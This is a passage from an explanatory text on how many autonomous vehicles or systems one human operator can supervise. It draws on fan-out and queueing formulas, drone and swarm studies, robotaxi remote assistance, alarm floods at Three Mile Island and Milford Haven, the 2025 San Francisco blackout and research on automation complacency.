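WTQ is time in the queue while the operator deals with another system, and WTSA is time lost because the operator lacks the situation awareness to realise that there is a problem. The Σ signs mean that all such waits are added together. The revised fan-out is

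FO = NT / (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1

The WTI in brackets is the time a vehicle also spends waiting while the operator works on its problem. Cummings and Mitchell count this wait as part of interaction time, so it adds nothing more to the sum.

If each drone in the example queues for 10 seconds and goes unnoticed for another 10, the fan-out becomes 180 / (20 + 10 + 10) + 1 = 5.5. Adding 20 seconds of waiting to a cycle of more than three minutes nearly halves the estimate.

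That arguably overcounts queueing time. While one drone queues, the operator is busy helping another, and the formula already counts that help as interaction time. But time is lost when a drone circles while the operator sits idle, unaware that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more conservative upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not as a prediction, so counting some time twice does little harm.

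They measured the waits in an experiment with 12 people, most of them in the military or training for it. Each participant supervised four simulated drones that attacked targets on a timetable, and had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Three people used each of four displays:

- a table of text
- the same information drawn as a timeline
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them
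- the timeline with automation that armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, which is management by exception

Each operator completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. Queueing time averaged 35 seconds, and operators spent an average of 82 seconds on a problem after selecting the drone. Needs went unnoticed for an average of 264 seconds. Typically, an operator forgot to arm and fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a dangerous area. Unnoticed need accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

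When the formula included the waits from the harder session, the estimated capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. A fan-out of 10 would drop to between 3.3 and 6.4. The 36% reduction occurred under management by exception, which should have removed most of the queueing and much of the interaction but could not make operators notice that a plan no longer worked.

The display that suggested ways to avoid busy periods gave operators more help than the plain timeline, but they unexpectedly used it in ways that made more work for themselves. They became absorbed in perfecting the timetable and sometimes created a new conflict by following the computer's advice on an old one. Meanwhile, they lost track of the drones, and long queues built up late in the session.

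The exact percentages are unreliable because only three people tested each display. The unnoticed waits also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 240 seconds, almost as large as the average. The software recorded a need as unnoticed whenever a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing, so it could not distinguish an operator who had missed the problem from one who was thinking about it. But unnoticed need was so much larger than queueing that the ranking is probably right, at least for a task like this one. This suggests that a control room could gain more by helping operators notice problems than by helping them work faster.

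### Why queues grow so quickly

Queueing was the smaller problem with four drones, but it gets worse faster than the number of systems rises. The standard formula for a queue with one server, in this case one operator, is

average wait = s × u / (1 − u)

where s is the average time to handle a request and u is utilisation. If requests take 30 seconds on average, the waits are as follows.

| Utilisation | Average wait, handling times vary | Average wait, every request takes exactly 30 seconds |
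|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 70% | 70 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 80% | 120 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 90% | 270 seconds | 135 seconds |

When an operator goes from being busy 80% of the time to 90%, they do only an eighth more work, but systems wait more than twice as long. This is because requests come in clumps, which the operator clears in their spare time, and at 90% they have half as much spare time as at 80%.

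The middle column assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate. One operator handles them in order, one at a time, and no system withdraws its request. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short times and a few very long ones. If every request took exactly 30 seconds, the waits would halve, as the last column shows.

Some of these assumptions are optimistic. Waits are longer when a tired operator slows down or when requests arrive together, as when a storm hits several drones. Software that puts urgent requests first can shorten the wait for those requests, but the others then wait longer.

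The formula overestimates the queue for a small fleet because it ignores the fact that a drone already waiting cannot send a second request. A version that accounts for this gives an average wait of about 10 seconds for five drones and about 40 seconds for ten, with the neglect and interaction times used above. The ten drones in the basic fan-out estimate would therefore wait, on average, twice as long as the help itself takes, unless they happened to need it in perfect rotation.

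It also means that wait time varies with the number of drones rather than being fixed for a given operator or drone. Someone who measures the waits with four drones and uses them in the revised formula to see whether one person could manage ten will get too high an answer, because the waits would be longer with ten. It is safest to measure the waits with about as many drones as the operator will have.

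A control centre can run many more systems per person if its operators share one queue of requests than if each operator is assigned a fixed set of systems, provided any operator can handle any request. If ten operators share a queue and each is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is about six seconds, compared with 120 seconds for a single operator who is equally busy. The wait is shorter because someone is usually free when several requests arrive close together.

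### What experiments have found

Cummings and Mitchell report that in earlier simulations, one person controlled 1 to 12 air vehicles or 1 to 8 ground vehicles, depending on how autonomous the vehicles were.

In a 2007 experiment, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles that were already in flight and largely flew themselves. The operators redirected the missiles to new targets that would not stay in place for long, while also doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they handle 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. The missile results also supported the idea that performance starts to suffer at 70% utilisation, when operators are busy 70% of the time.

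*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gave experienced drone pilots more to do for each machine. Six pilots, five of them licensed, wore mixed-reality headsets and supervised drones inspecting five buildings in a simulated city. The headset showed each drone's position in a three-dimensional miniature of the city. The drones inspected the buildings by themselves, but pilots had to relaunch them after charging and steer a drone by hand when it lost its GPS signal. Pilots could also change the drones' routes. Each pilot completed three seven-minute missions, with 5, 10 and 15 drones in varying order. The researchers paused each mission three times to ask the pilot what was happening.

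Before the main study, Xu and colleagues used trial runs to estimate the fan-out. A relaunch took the pilot about 5 seconds, a change of route 51 seconds and a manual rescue 38 seconds. The average interaction, weighted by how often each type was needed, took 24.8 seconds, and each drone needed one about every 263 seconds. The fan-out is therefore 263 / 24.8, or 10.6. There is no need to add 1 to this ratio, because the 263 seconds already include the interaction.

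By the same figures, each drone takes up about 9.4% of a pilot's time. The first row of the table below is calculated from that percentage, and the total in the fifth row is the number of drones multiplied by the average per drone. The other rows are the study's own averages.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utilisation | 47% | 94% | 142% |
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
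| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered in total | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones while maintaining situation awareness. The upper end seems generous, because the pilots' awareness of the drones' condition dropped by about a quarter between 5 and 10 drones, then hardly changed beyond 10. They kept up with the mission but knew less about which drones were in trouble, which a supervisor needs to know. One pilot said that 5 would be comfortable, 10 would be "pushing it", and 15 was only for a simulator.

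Output per drone is a poor guide here to how many drones one pilot can supervise. Each drone covered almost as many inspection points in a fleet of ten as in a fleet of five, so a manager who looked only at output would have seen nothing wrong. The later drop, from 38.2 points per drone to 32.1 in a fleet of 15, may have little to do with the pilots. The buildings had only 532 points, and the 15 drones covered about 90% of them, so some drones were probably running out of places to inspect.

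Supervising 15 drones should have taken 142% of a pilot's time, but the pilots managed it by doing less for each drone. One pilot rerouted drones in a small fleet to finish the smaller buildings first, but with a large fleet concentrated on keeping the drones safe and stopped trying to improve the plan. Route changes account for about half of the expected interaction time. Without them, the estimated fan-out doubles to about 22, and 15 drones take up about 69% of a pilot's time, just inside the 70% limit. A pilot who skips this optional work can therefore supervise many more drones, but the job no longer includes improving the plan.

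Six pilots are too few for precise conclusions, and seven minutes is too short for boredom or fatigue to set in. Xu and colleagues also expect fan-out to be lower than 10.6 in real operations, because poor video, communication delays and greater danger would lengthen the interactions.

People have supervised far more robots at once when the robots operate as a swarm. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called OFFSET in which teams sent swarms of small air and ground robots through mock towns at army training sites. In its last field exercise, in 2021, a single commander deployed a swarm of about 100 robots. The commander's estimated workload often rose above the threshold for overload, but the missions still succeeded.

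A swarm commander gives orders to groups of robots. They tell a group to surround a building, and software works out which robot goes where. If 100 robots act as eight groups, the fan-out that matters is eight. The commander can also ignore most individual failures, because losing a robot from a swarm is acceptable, unlike losing an inspection drone above a city street. But the commander has less control over any single robot. Xu and colleagues note that I3, a virtual-reality interface for commanding swarms, supports planning for a whole fleet but makes the user leave the mission view to control one vehicle.

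Two pilots in the FleetScape study asked for something similar, with drones grouped by the building they were inspecting. Xu and colleagues think grouping could help, but warn that an operator must still consider the state of each drone. For example, an order to the group will not fix one drone's flat battery.

The experiments' results differ largely because the researchers counted different things. A missile needs a new target now and then, an inspection drone may need a pilot to steer it out of trouble, and a swarm robot may never get any individual attention. The researchers also defined success differently. If Xu and colleagues had judged their pilots only by whether the mission continued, as one might judge a swarm commander, 15 drones would have looked manageable. A number from one of these studies is useful to a control room only if the room's operators do roughly the same work as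 the study's participants, to roughly the same standard.

### Robotaxis and delivery robots

The number of vehicles per staff member at robotaxi companies looks much higher than in the experiments. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles.

The fleet covers a little over four million miles a week, an average of only about 8 miles an hour for each vehicle, day and night. Many of the vehicles must be parked or charging at any given moment, so there are probably a good deal fewer than 43 on the road for each agent.

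The same page mentions more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. Even if they were always busy, they would not have time to drive the cars remotely, as some people suspect they do. How busy they actually are is unknown. The agents include a specialist team that deals with collisions and the police, and such cases can take far longer than a question about a blocked lane.

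Waymo's agents answer requests from the vehicles rather than watching them, and each request goes to an available agent with the right certification. In a letter to Edward Markey, a US senator who questioned seven companies about remote assistance, Waymo wrote that an exchange typically lasts seconds and that the agent then returns to a general pool. This is the shared queue described above, with very short handling times. Waymo also wrote that the vehicles resolve the great majority of their requests themselves before an agent answers, so many requests take little or none of an agent's time.

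One person can easily answer requests from 43 cars if the cars seldom send them, but cannot usefully watch 43 cars. If one of those agents gave each of 43 moving vehicles a one-second glance in turn, they would see each one every 43 seconds. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers almost 600 metres in that time. The workload of an agent who answers requests depends on how many requests arrive and how long each one takes, and hardly at all on the number of vehicles.

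When operators respond to vehicles' requests for help, they rarely overlook a vehicle that needs attention, which was the main problem in Cummings and Mitchell's results. This applies only to problems the vehicle can detect. A high ratio of vehicles to operators therefore depends on how well the software detects its own difficulties, and the ratio is not evidence that the software detects them reliably.

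The number of vehicles one person can supervise also depends on what a vehicle does while it waits for help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck should remain safe even if no specialist responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. If waiting is safe, a company can let its operators be busier. But a safe stop can still disrupt traffic. In Colley and colleagues' simulated road works, a vehicle that waited too long caused a jam in its lane.

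None of the fan-out formulas account for quick answers that are wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) describes a federal investigation into a Waymo vehicle that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. Nothing in the report's account suggests that the agent was overworked, and a company that measures only waiting and handling times would have recorded the exchange as a success.

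Outsiders cannot know how busy these operators are, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help. Waymo also withheld its detailed ratios of operators to vehicles as confidential, although readers can calculate an overall ratio from the two totals it published. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that it monitors its operators' utilisation in real time and, when necessary, calls in more operators, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. This is more useful than a fixed ratio, because rising utilisation makes queues grow.

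One operator at the South Korean food-delivery company Baemin can now oversee more than 20 delivery robots, up from two or three when the robot service began in February 2025, according to the Korea Times' *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026). The company credits a change in its monitoring system, which used to require operators to watch every robot continuously and now assigns them a task only when a robot needs help.

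Better robots must also have contributed. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of what they were. If each robot makes deliveries at the same rate and each intervention takes as long as before, the fan-out formula implies that an operator can supervise about eight times as many robots, or 16 to 24 instead of two or three. The fall in interventions could therefore account for the whole increase. But an operator who still had to watch every robot could not have used the time this freed, so the company's explanation may also be right.

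Baemin has only a little over 20 robots in the area, so the claim that one person can oversee 20 covers roughly the whole fleet and is no evidence that one person could oversee 40. The 99.2% in the headline is a share of distance, not of time. The remaining 0.8% of a monthly total of about 7,000 kilometres is about 56 kilometres, or roughly 130 metres for every hour the service runs. That distance doesn't measure how much time operators spend helping robots, because a robot stuck against a kerb covers no distance while someone works out how to free it.

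Serve Robotics, which runs more than 2,000 delivery robots in the United States, has reported a smaller improvement. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports that new navigation software cut interventions by a third in its early rollout. If the remaining interventions take as long as before, each operator could handle 50 percent more robots. But the software may well have removed the easy cases first, in which case the remaining ones would take longer on average and the gain would be smaller.

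### Rules on how many

Rules on how many systems one person may supervise range from strict limits to none. The American rule for small commercial drones, which took effect in 2016, allows a pilot to operate only one at a time unless the aviation regulator grants a waiver. That limit made sense for a pilot with a joystick and an aircraft in sight, but it fits poorly with drones that plan their own routes.

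The United States has no federal standards on remote assistance for road vehicles, Markey's office found, and so no federal limit on how many vehicles one operator may support. Chinese regulators, by contrast, long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the requirement, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

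A limit of three vehicles is reasonable if the operator has to watch them and may need to step in immediately. An operator who only answers requests could sit idle for most of a shift under that limit, as bored as Hart's operators were. But a ratio that suits a fleet on an ordinary day may be far too high when the software is new or the streets are flooded. A rule could instead limit how long a vehicle may wait for help, or how busy its operators may be, and the ratio would follow from that limit. To enforce such a rule, regulators would need the request rates and handling times that the companies declined to give Markey.

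## What happens when many systems need attention at the same time?

Staffing based on an average day assumes that systems need help at unrelated times. Suppose one operator looks after 40 vehicles, and each needs 30 seconds of help once an hour. That is 20 minutes of work an hour, and if the requests arrive at random, the queueing formula gives an average wait of about 7.5 seconds. If all 40 vehicles need help at once, the work still takes 20 minutes, but the average wait is almost ten minutes and the last vehicle waits 19 and a half minutes.

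Vehicles in one city share the same weather, phone network, power grid and software, and any of these can cause dozens of them to request help at the same time. Records from ordinary days don't show this risk. If requests were independent, ten would fall in the same half-minute less than once in 200,000 years.

Sharing a queue of requests among operators works well when requests arrive at random, but it helps little when a single cause triggers many at once. With ten operators and 400 vehicles, the last vehicle would still wait 19 and a half minutes if all 400 needed help at the same time. In such cases, sharing helps only if some of the vehicles are unaffected, for example because they are in another city.

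A single burst of requests eventually ends. Delays are worse if the cause persists and each vehicle, once helped, drives for two minutes before it needs help with another obstacle. One operator needs 20 minutes to help all 40 vehicles, so each drives for two minutes and then stands still for 18.

### How one fault sets off many alarms

In connected machinery, a single failure can cause a burst of alarms. When a spacecraft loses an electrical bus, a line that supplies power to a group of equipment, every pump and computer on that bus stops and may raise an alarm. The equipment that the pumps were cooling then heats up and raises more alarms.

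David Woods and Emily Patterson, who study how people handle trouble in complex work, call the effect on operators escalation. In *How Unexpected Events Produce an Escalation of Cognitive and Coordinative Demands* (2001), they argue that as a problem spreads, the people dealing with it have to monitor more and make a harder diagnosis, while also bringing in colleagues, briefing them and agreeing on a plan. A display that was slightly awkward on a quiet day becomes a serious obstacle, because operators need it constantly and have no time to work around its faults.

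Escalation can also make each request take longer than the 30 seconds used in the calculation above. If the confusion lengthens each request to 45 seconds, the last of the 40 vehicles waits more than 29 minutes.

Even a single alarm can take effort to diagnose. Stanton, in *Alarm initiated activities*, gives the example of an alarm for an overheated pump that fills a tank. The pump may be faulty, the vessel it draws from may be empty, the pipe may be blocked or leaking, or someone may have left a valve closed. Control-room engineers typically report that they decide quickly whether to ignore an alarm, monitor it, try a simple fix or investigate. Even when they suspect that an alarm needs investigating, they may try the simple fix first to see what happens. This is reasonable with one alarm, but with 50 linked alarms it is hard to tell which fix had which effect.

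Stanton also describes experiments by Moray and Rotenberg in which people who were busy with one fault took no action on another, even though eye tracking showed them looking at it. Psychologists call this cognitive lockup. Working through faults one at a time can help, because an operator who switches between them may forget where they were with the first. But it is a poor strategy if the first fault is only a symptom of another.

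### Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the Three Mile Island accident of 28 March 1979, reported that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. One operator told the commission of wanting to throw the alarm panel away. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind at one point.

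The operators did not realise that the relief valve was open. A light on the panel had gone out, and they took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the signal holding the valve open had stopped. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, so a high temperature there seemed normal. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were on a panel behind the main one. The operators believed that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps. Two hours and 22 minutes passed before someone stopped the leak by closing a second valve.

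The operators also had a second fault to deal with. About eight minutes into the accident, one of them found that closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. The commission judged that this fault by itself did not much affect the outcome, but that it distracted the operators while they were trying to understand the main one.

On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and started a fire. Staff shut down most of the units but kept running the cracking unit, which turns heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. A valve that should have let liquid out of a column in that unit was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid backed up and overflowed into the flare system, where it filled a drum and broke a corroded pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.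 The explosion and fires injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

The official inquiry, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. The alarms they did not pick out included one for a high liquid level in the drum. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms throughout the five hours before the explosion.

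Both accidents had causes other than the alarms. In each, the control room showed the position of a crucial valve wrongly, and would have done so even without the alarms. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also reports that staff had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences, and criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. But operators need time to check a doubtful indicator against other readings, and the flood of alarms used up that time.

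Better displays might have compared inflow with outflow for the operators. HSE found that the control-room graphics gave no proper overview of the process, and the inquiry recommended adding summaries of how much material enters and leaves each part of a plant. At Milford Haven, such a summary would have shown liquid entering the column and none leaving.

### How many alarms are too many?

Standards bodies and industry groups have since tried to quantify how much an operator can handle. An association of companies that use engineering equipment first published the best-known British guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The guide grades the average alarm rate per operator during normal running as follows.

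| Average rate | Judgement |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Fewer than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

EEMUA 191 rates fewer than 10 alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable, and 20 to 100 as hard to cope with. Above 100, it predicts that operators will abandon the alarm system, as the operator at Three Mile Island wanted to. The final rate at Milford Haven was equivalent to 257 alarms in ten minutes.

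ISA-18.2, the American standard, dates from 2009 and has similar figures. Under it, about 150 alarms a day per operator is acceptable and about 300 is the most that is manageable. But a daily total has the same weakness as an average request rate, since all 150 alarms could arrive in a quarter of an hour. The standard therefore also covers alarm floods, periods when alarms arrive faster than an operator can assess them. It defines a flood as more than 10 alarms in ten minutes and sets a target for floods to take up less than about 1% of the time.

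A plant could meet even that target despite a barrage of alarms as long as Milford Haven's, if the rest of the month were quiet. Under the standard, the target is assessed using at least 30 days of data, and five hours is only 0.7% of 30 days. The plant would fail a separate target of no more than 10 alarms in even the worst ten minutes, which is more useful for judging how a control room would cope in an emergency.

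These limits apply to alarms that an operator has to diagnose, and they don't transfer directly to robotaxis. An agent who needs 30 seconds to answer each question could answer 14 questions in ten minutes and still be busy only 70% of the time.

### Reducing the flood

The usual first step is to remove alarms that nobody needs. HSE says every alarm should be useful and relevant and have a defined response, so an alarm that requires no action should be removed. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), written for chemical engineers, covers this review and links it to two warning measures, critical alarms per operator hour and standing alarms, which are alarms that stay on. Removing an alarm carries some risk, because an alarm with no response of its own may still be a clue to something else. A plant can reduce that risk by keeping the reading on a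 display.

Many alarms are useful only in some conditions. A low-flow alarm, for example, is no use once the operator has switched the pump off. HPOG, which advises the oil and gas industry on human performance, suggests that companies ask whether overload is a particular problem during start-up and shutdown, when a plant passes through many states that would be abnormal at other times. Software can suppress the alarms expected in each state.

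At Three Mile Island, the relief valve was supposed to open briefly when the pressure rose, so a hot pipe beyond it was normal for a short time. A rule that hid the pipe's temperature alarm after every reactor shutdown would have hidden one of the best clues that the valve was stuck open. Such a rule would be safer if it expired after a few minutes and showed operators what it was hiding.

Grouping replaces several related alarms with one, which can help with diagnosis if they share a cause, such as the failed electrical bus. But once a group's alarm is on, the operator may see no sign of a new problem within the group. If the whole flare system at Milford Haven had shared a single alarm, an early, minor problem could have kept that alarm on until the drum filled.

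Priorities don't reduce the number of alarms, but they show operators where to start. EEMUA 191 suggests making about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. HSE found Milford Haven's alarms poorly prioritised, but the suggested split would still have left operators with too many urgent ones. If 5% of the 275 alarms had been high priority, about 14 would have arrived in under 11 minutes, which is a flood by the American definition even without the other 261. Engineers also have to set most priorities in advance, one alarm at a time, and cannot know which low-priority alarm will matter when several things fail together.

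### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks out of caution in its early days. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts.

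Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The company detected some dark signals as early as noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. The company doesn't explain in the filing why the surge came so late. Nightfall may have contributed, since the sun set just before five.

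During those 11 hours, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, so the system worked most of the time. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo says that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that after over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 cars were in the area, so that figure must refer to stops. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve 63 cars by hand, which matches the remaining 4% of stops.

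The number of stops is a poor measure of the harm, because a two-minute stop counts the same as an hour-long one. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. SFCTA reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

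Coordination also broke down, much as Woods and Patterson would predict. The surge in requests delayed answers on the hotline Waymo provides for police and firefighters. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that emergency calls in the city rose by 40%. While handling these extra calls, dispatchers rang Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line.

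Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, a Stanford University centre on law and technology, noticed that some of the stuck robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive may clear a car to go while another stalled car is blocking it. To undo a jam like that, somebody has to see the whole street and decide which car should move first.

### Who or what was at fault?

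Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. The timeline partly supports this, since Waymo knew of dark signals for about five hours before the surge and then took almost another hour to suspend the service. But the software also contributed, because the cars' rule of asking and waiting created the queue. That rule caused little trouble with a small fleet but much more with hundreds of cars in one blackout.

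In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, who measured wait times with Mitchell, calls for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Extra agents would certainly have shortened the queue. But if a company hired enough agents to answer a whole fleet at once, they would have almost nothing to do on other days, so it would probably have to train staff from other jobs and call them in instead.

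Waymo focused on reducing the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context so that they ask less often. This is the same remedy as suppressing alarms by plant state, and it carries the same kind of risk. A car that no longer asks may enter a junction where an agent would have told it to wait. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals also triggers an internal alert, but only after the surge has begun, when staff could have marked the region hours earlier.

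Regulators have dealt with the consequences more than the cause. Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that the blackout raised no issues for it to address in its current proceeding. Baker (2026), in *Track 1A Decision*, a commissioner's proposed decision in that proceeding, has sections on matters such as permits and airports but none on the blackout. The state's vehicle regulator went further, with rules that require companies to respond to calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and allow local officials to order vehicles out of an area electronically (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement*). The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Companies must also report immobilised vehicles, as Transport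 Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* notes. The 30-second limit should help emergency workers who call the company, but it does not cover requests for help from the cars themselves, which may still wait much longer.

### Other mass stoppages in 2026

In the Chinese city of Wuhan, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the evening of 31 March 2026, some of them in fast traffic, apparently because of a fault in the robotaxi system itself. Police blamed a system malfunction, AP reported, and nobody was injured. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the first cars stopped at 8:57 p.m. and that the city's fleet numbered over 1,000.

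One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Another told City News Service (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*) that they were stuck on a ring road for nearly two hours, with lorries passing on both sides, while the system repeatedly cut off calls for help. A stop that is safe for one car on a quiet street may be dangerous on a fast road, and a company that relies on safe stops needs enough staff to deal with many stopped cars at once.

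San Francisco had two more episodes. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. A remote agent can do little for a car with a flat battery, so the cars were probably waiting mainly for people who could fetch them. In November, Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) relayed a local report that several cars had stalled after heavy rain. That event was much smaller, but heavy rain, like gridlock, can affect many cars at once.

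### Three ways to understand data overload

In *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (2002), Woods, Patterson and Emilie Roth think the main difficulty is finding what matters when that depends on the context. A reading takes its meaning from other readings, from how they have been changing and from what the operator is trying to do, so nobody can decide in advance which data will be important. Companies tend to respond to overload by showing operators less or by hiring more of them. Some people see overload as too much on the screen and want to remove some of it, while others see it as more data than anyone can get through in the time and want more staff or software to share the load. Woods and colleagues think both views miss the main difficulty.

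Clutter was much of the problem at Milford Haven, where 275 alarms made it hard to notice the one about the drum. It doesn't describe the problem at Three Mile Island well, because the operators there needed to see more information from the tank gauges, which were out of sight behind the main panel.

In San Francisco, each question was fairly simple, but there were too many for the agents on duty. The pattern of the requests also mattered, because an agent who sees one junction at a time can answer every question correctly and still not know that a third of the city has lost power. Waymo's new alert checks for that pattern.

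The hot pipe at Three Mile Island is the best example of the third view. The operators knew that the temperature was high, and reading one number took little work. But the same reading could be harmless a minute after the valve opened and alarming an hour later, and it meant less to people who were used to a leaking valve.

But almost any accident will seem to fit this view in hindsight, because an investigator can nearly always find a reading that would have given the answer. This view is also much harder to act on than the other two. A manager can count alarms and hire agents, but software can supply context only for situations its designers have thought of. For example, a flag that signals a power cut to Waymo's cars doesn't help them on a flooded street.

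## Why do operators miss faults in automation that usually works?

During an alarm flood, operators have far more to check than they can manage. On most shifts, though, the software handles almost everything correctly, and operators who double-check its work repeatedly find that they didn't need to.

Complacency is the habit of checking automation less often than its risk of failure warrants. Researchers first described it in people who monitor a process that runs itself, such as pilots with an autopilot. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation without giving other evidence its proper weight. It can lead to an omission error, in which the operator misses a problem because the software raised no alarm, or a commission error, in which the operator follows wrong advice.

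Complacency and automation bias are connected through attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. An operator with a log to fill in and a colleague to answer will take time from the task the software is doing, because it seems least likely to need it. If the software then gives advice, the operator may accept it without checking it. The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners.

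Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, suggest that an operator's habit of checking less can reinforce itself. Each piece of correct advice raises the operator's trust, so they check a little less. As long as the software keeps working, checking less has no bad consequences to discourage them.

### A simulated spacecraft cabin

To test such ideas, researchers need to know what an operator looked at before accepting advice. AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, records this. Hockey and colleagues built the original version to study how stress affects people doing complex work.

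Five subsystems control the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. They run automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. A master alarm then turns red, and a diagnostic aid called AFIRA names the fault. The participant picks a repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, and in most versions the participant has to keep the cabin air within limits by hand during that time. If the repair was wrong, the alarm stays red and the manual work continues.

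The tank levels, flow rates and graphs that could confirm a diagnosis are hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each then appears for ten seconds. As secondary tasks, participants must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and occasionally click on an icon to confirm the communication link.

The computer logs every click, so researchers can compare what a participant opened with what a complete check requires. In the 2012 version, the simplest faults take two readings to confirm and harder ones take three or four. The hardest take two readings and two trial adjustments to the system, because two different faults produce the same readings. The log can't confirm that participants took in the readings they opened.

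### Following a wrong diagnosis

In *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) compared three kinds of help in an early version of the task. One guided operators in finding faults, another diagnosed the fault and advised on recovery, and the most automated also carried out the recovery, subject to the operator's approval or veto. All three made diagnoses faster and more accurate, but the help failed completely in 10% of trials.

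Lorenz and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that the failure slowed people who were used to diagnosis and advice more than people who were used to having everything done for them. A possible reason, based on the log of what they looked at, is that software that carried out the recovery had left people free to study the fault. Manzey and colleagues are wary of this result because the most automated version gave people a fixed time to veto its plan, so the groups worked under different time pressure.

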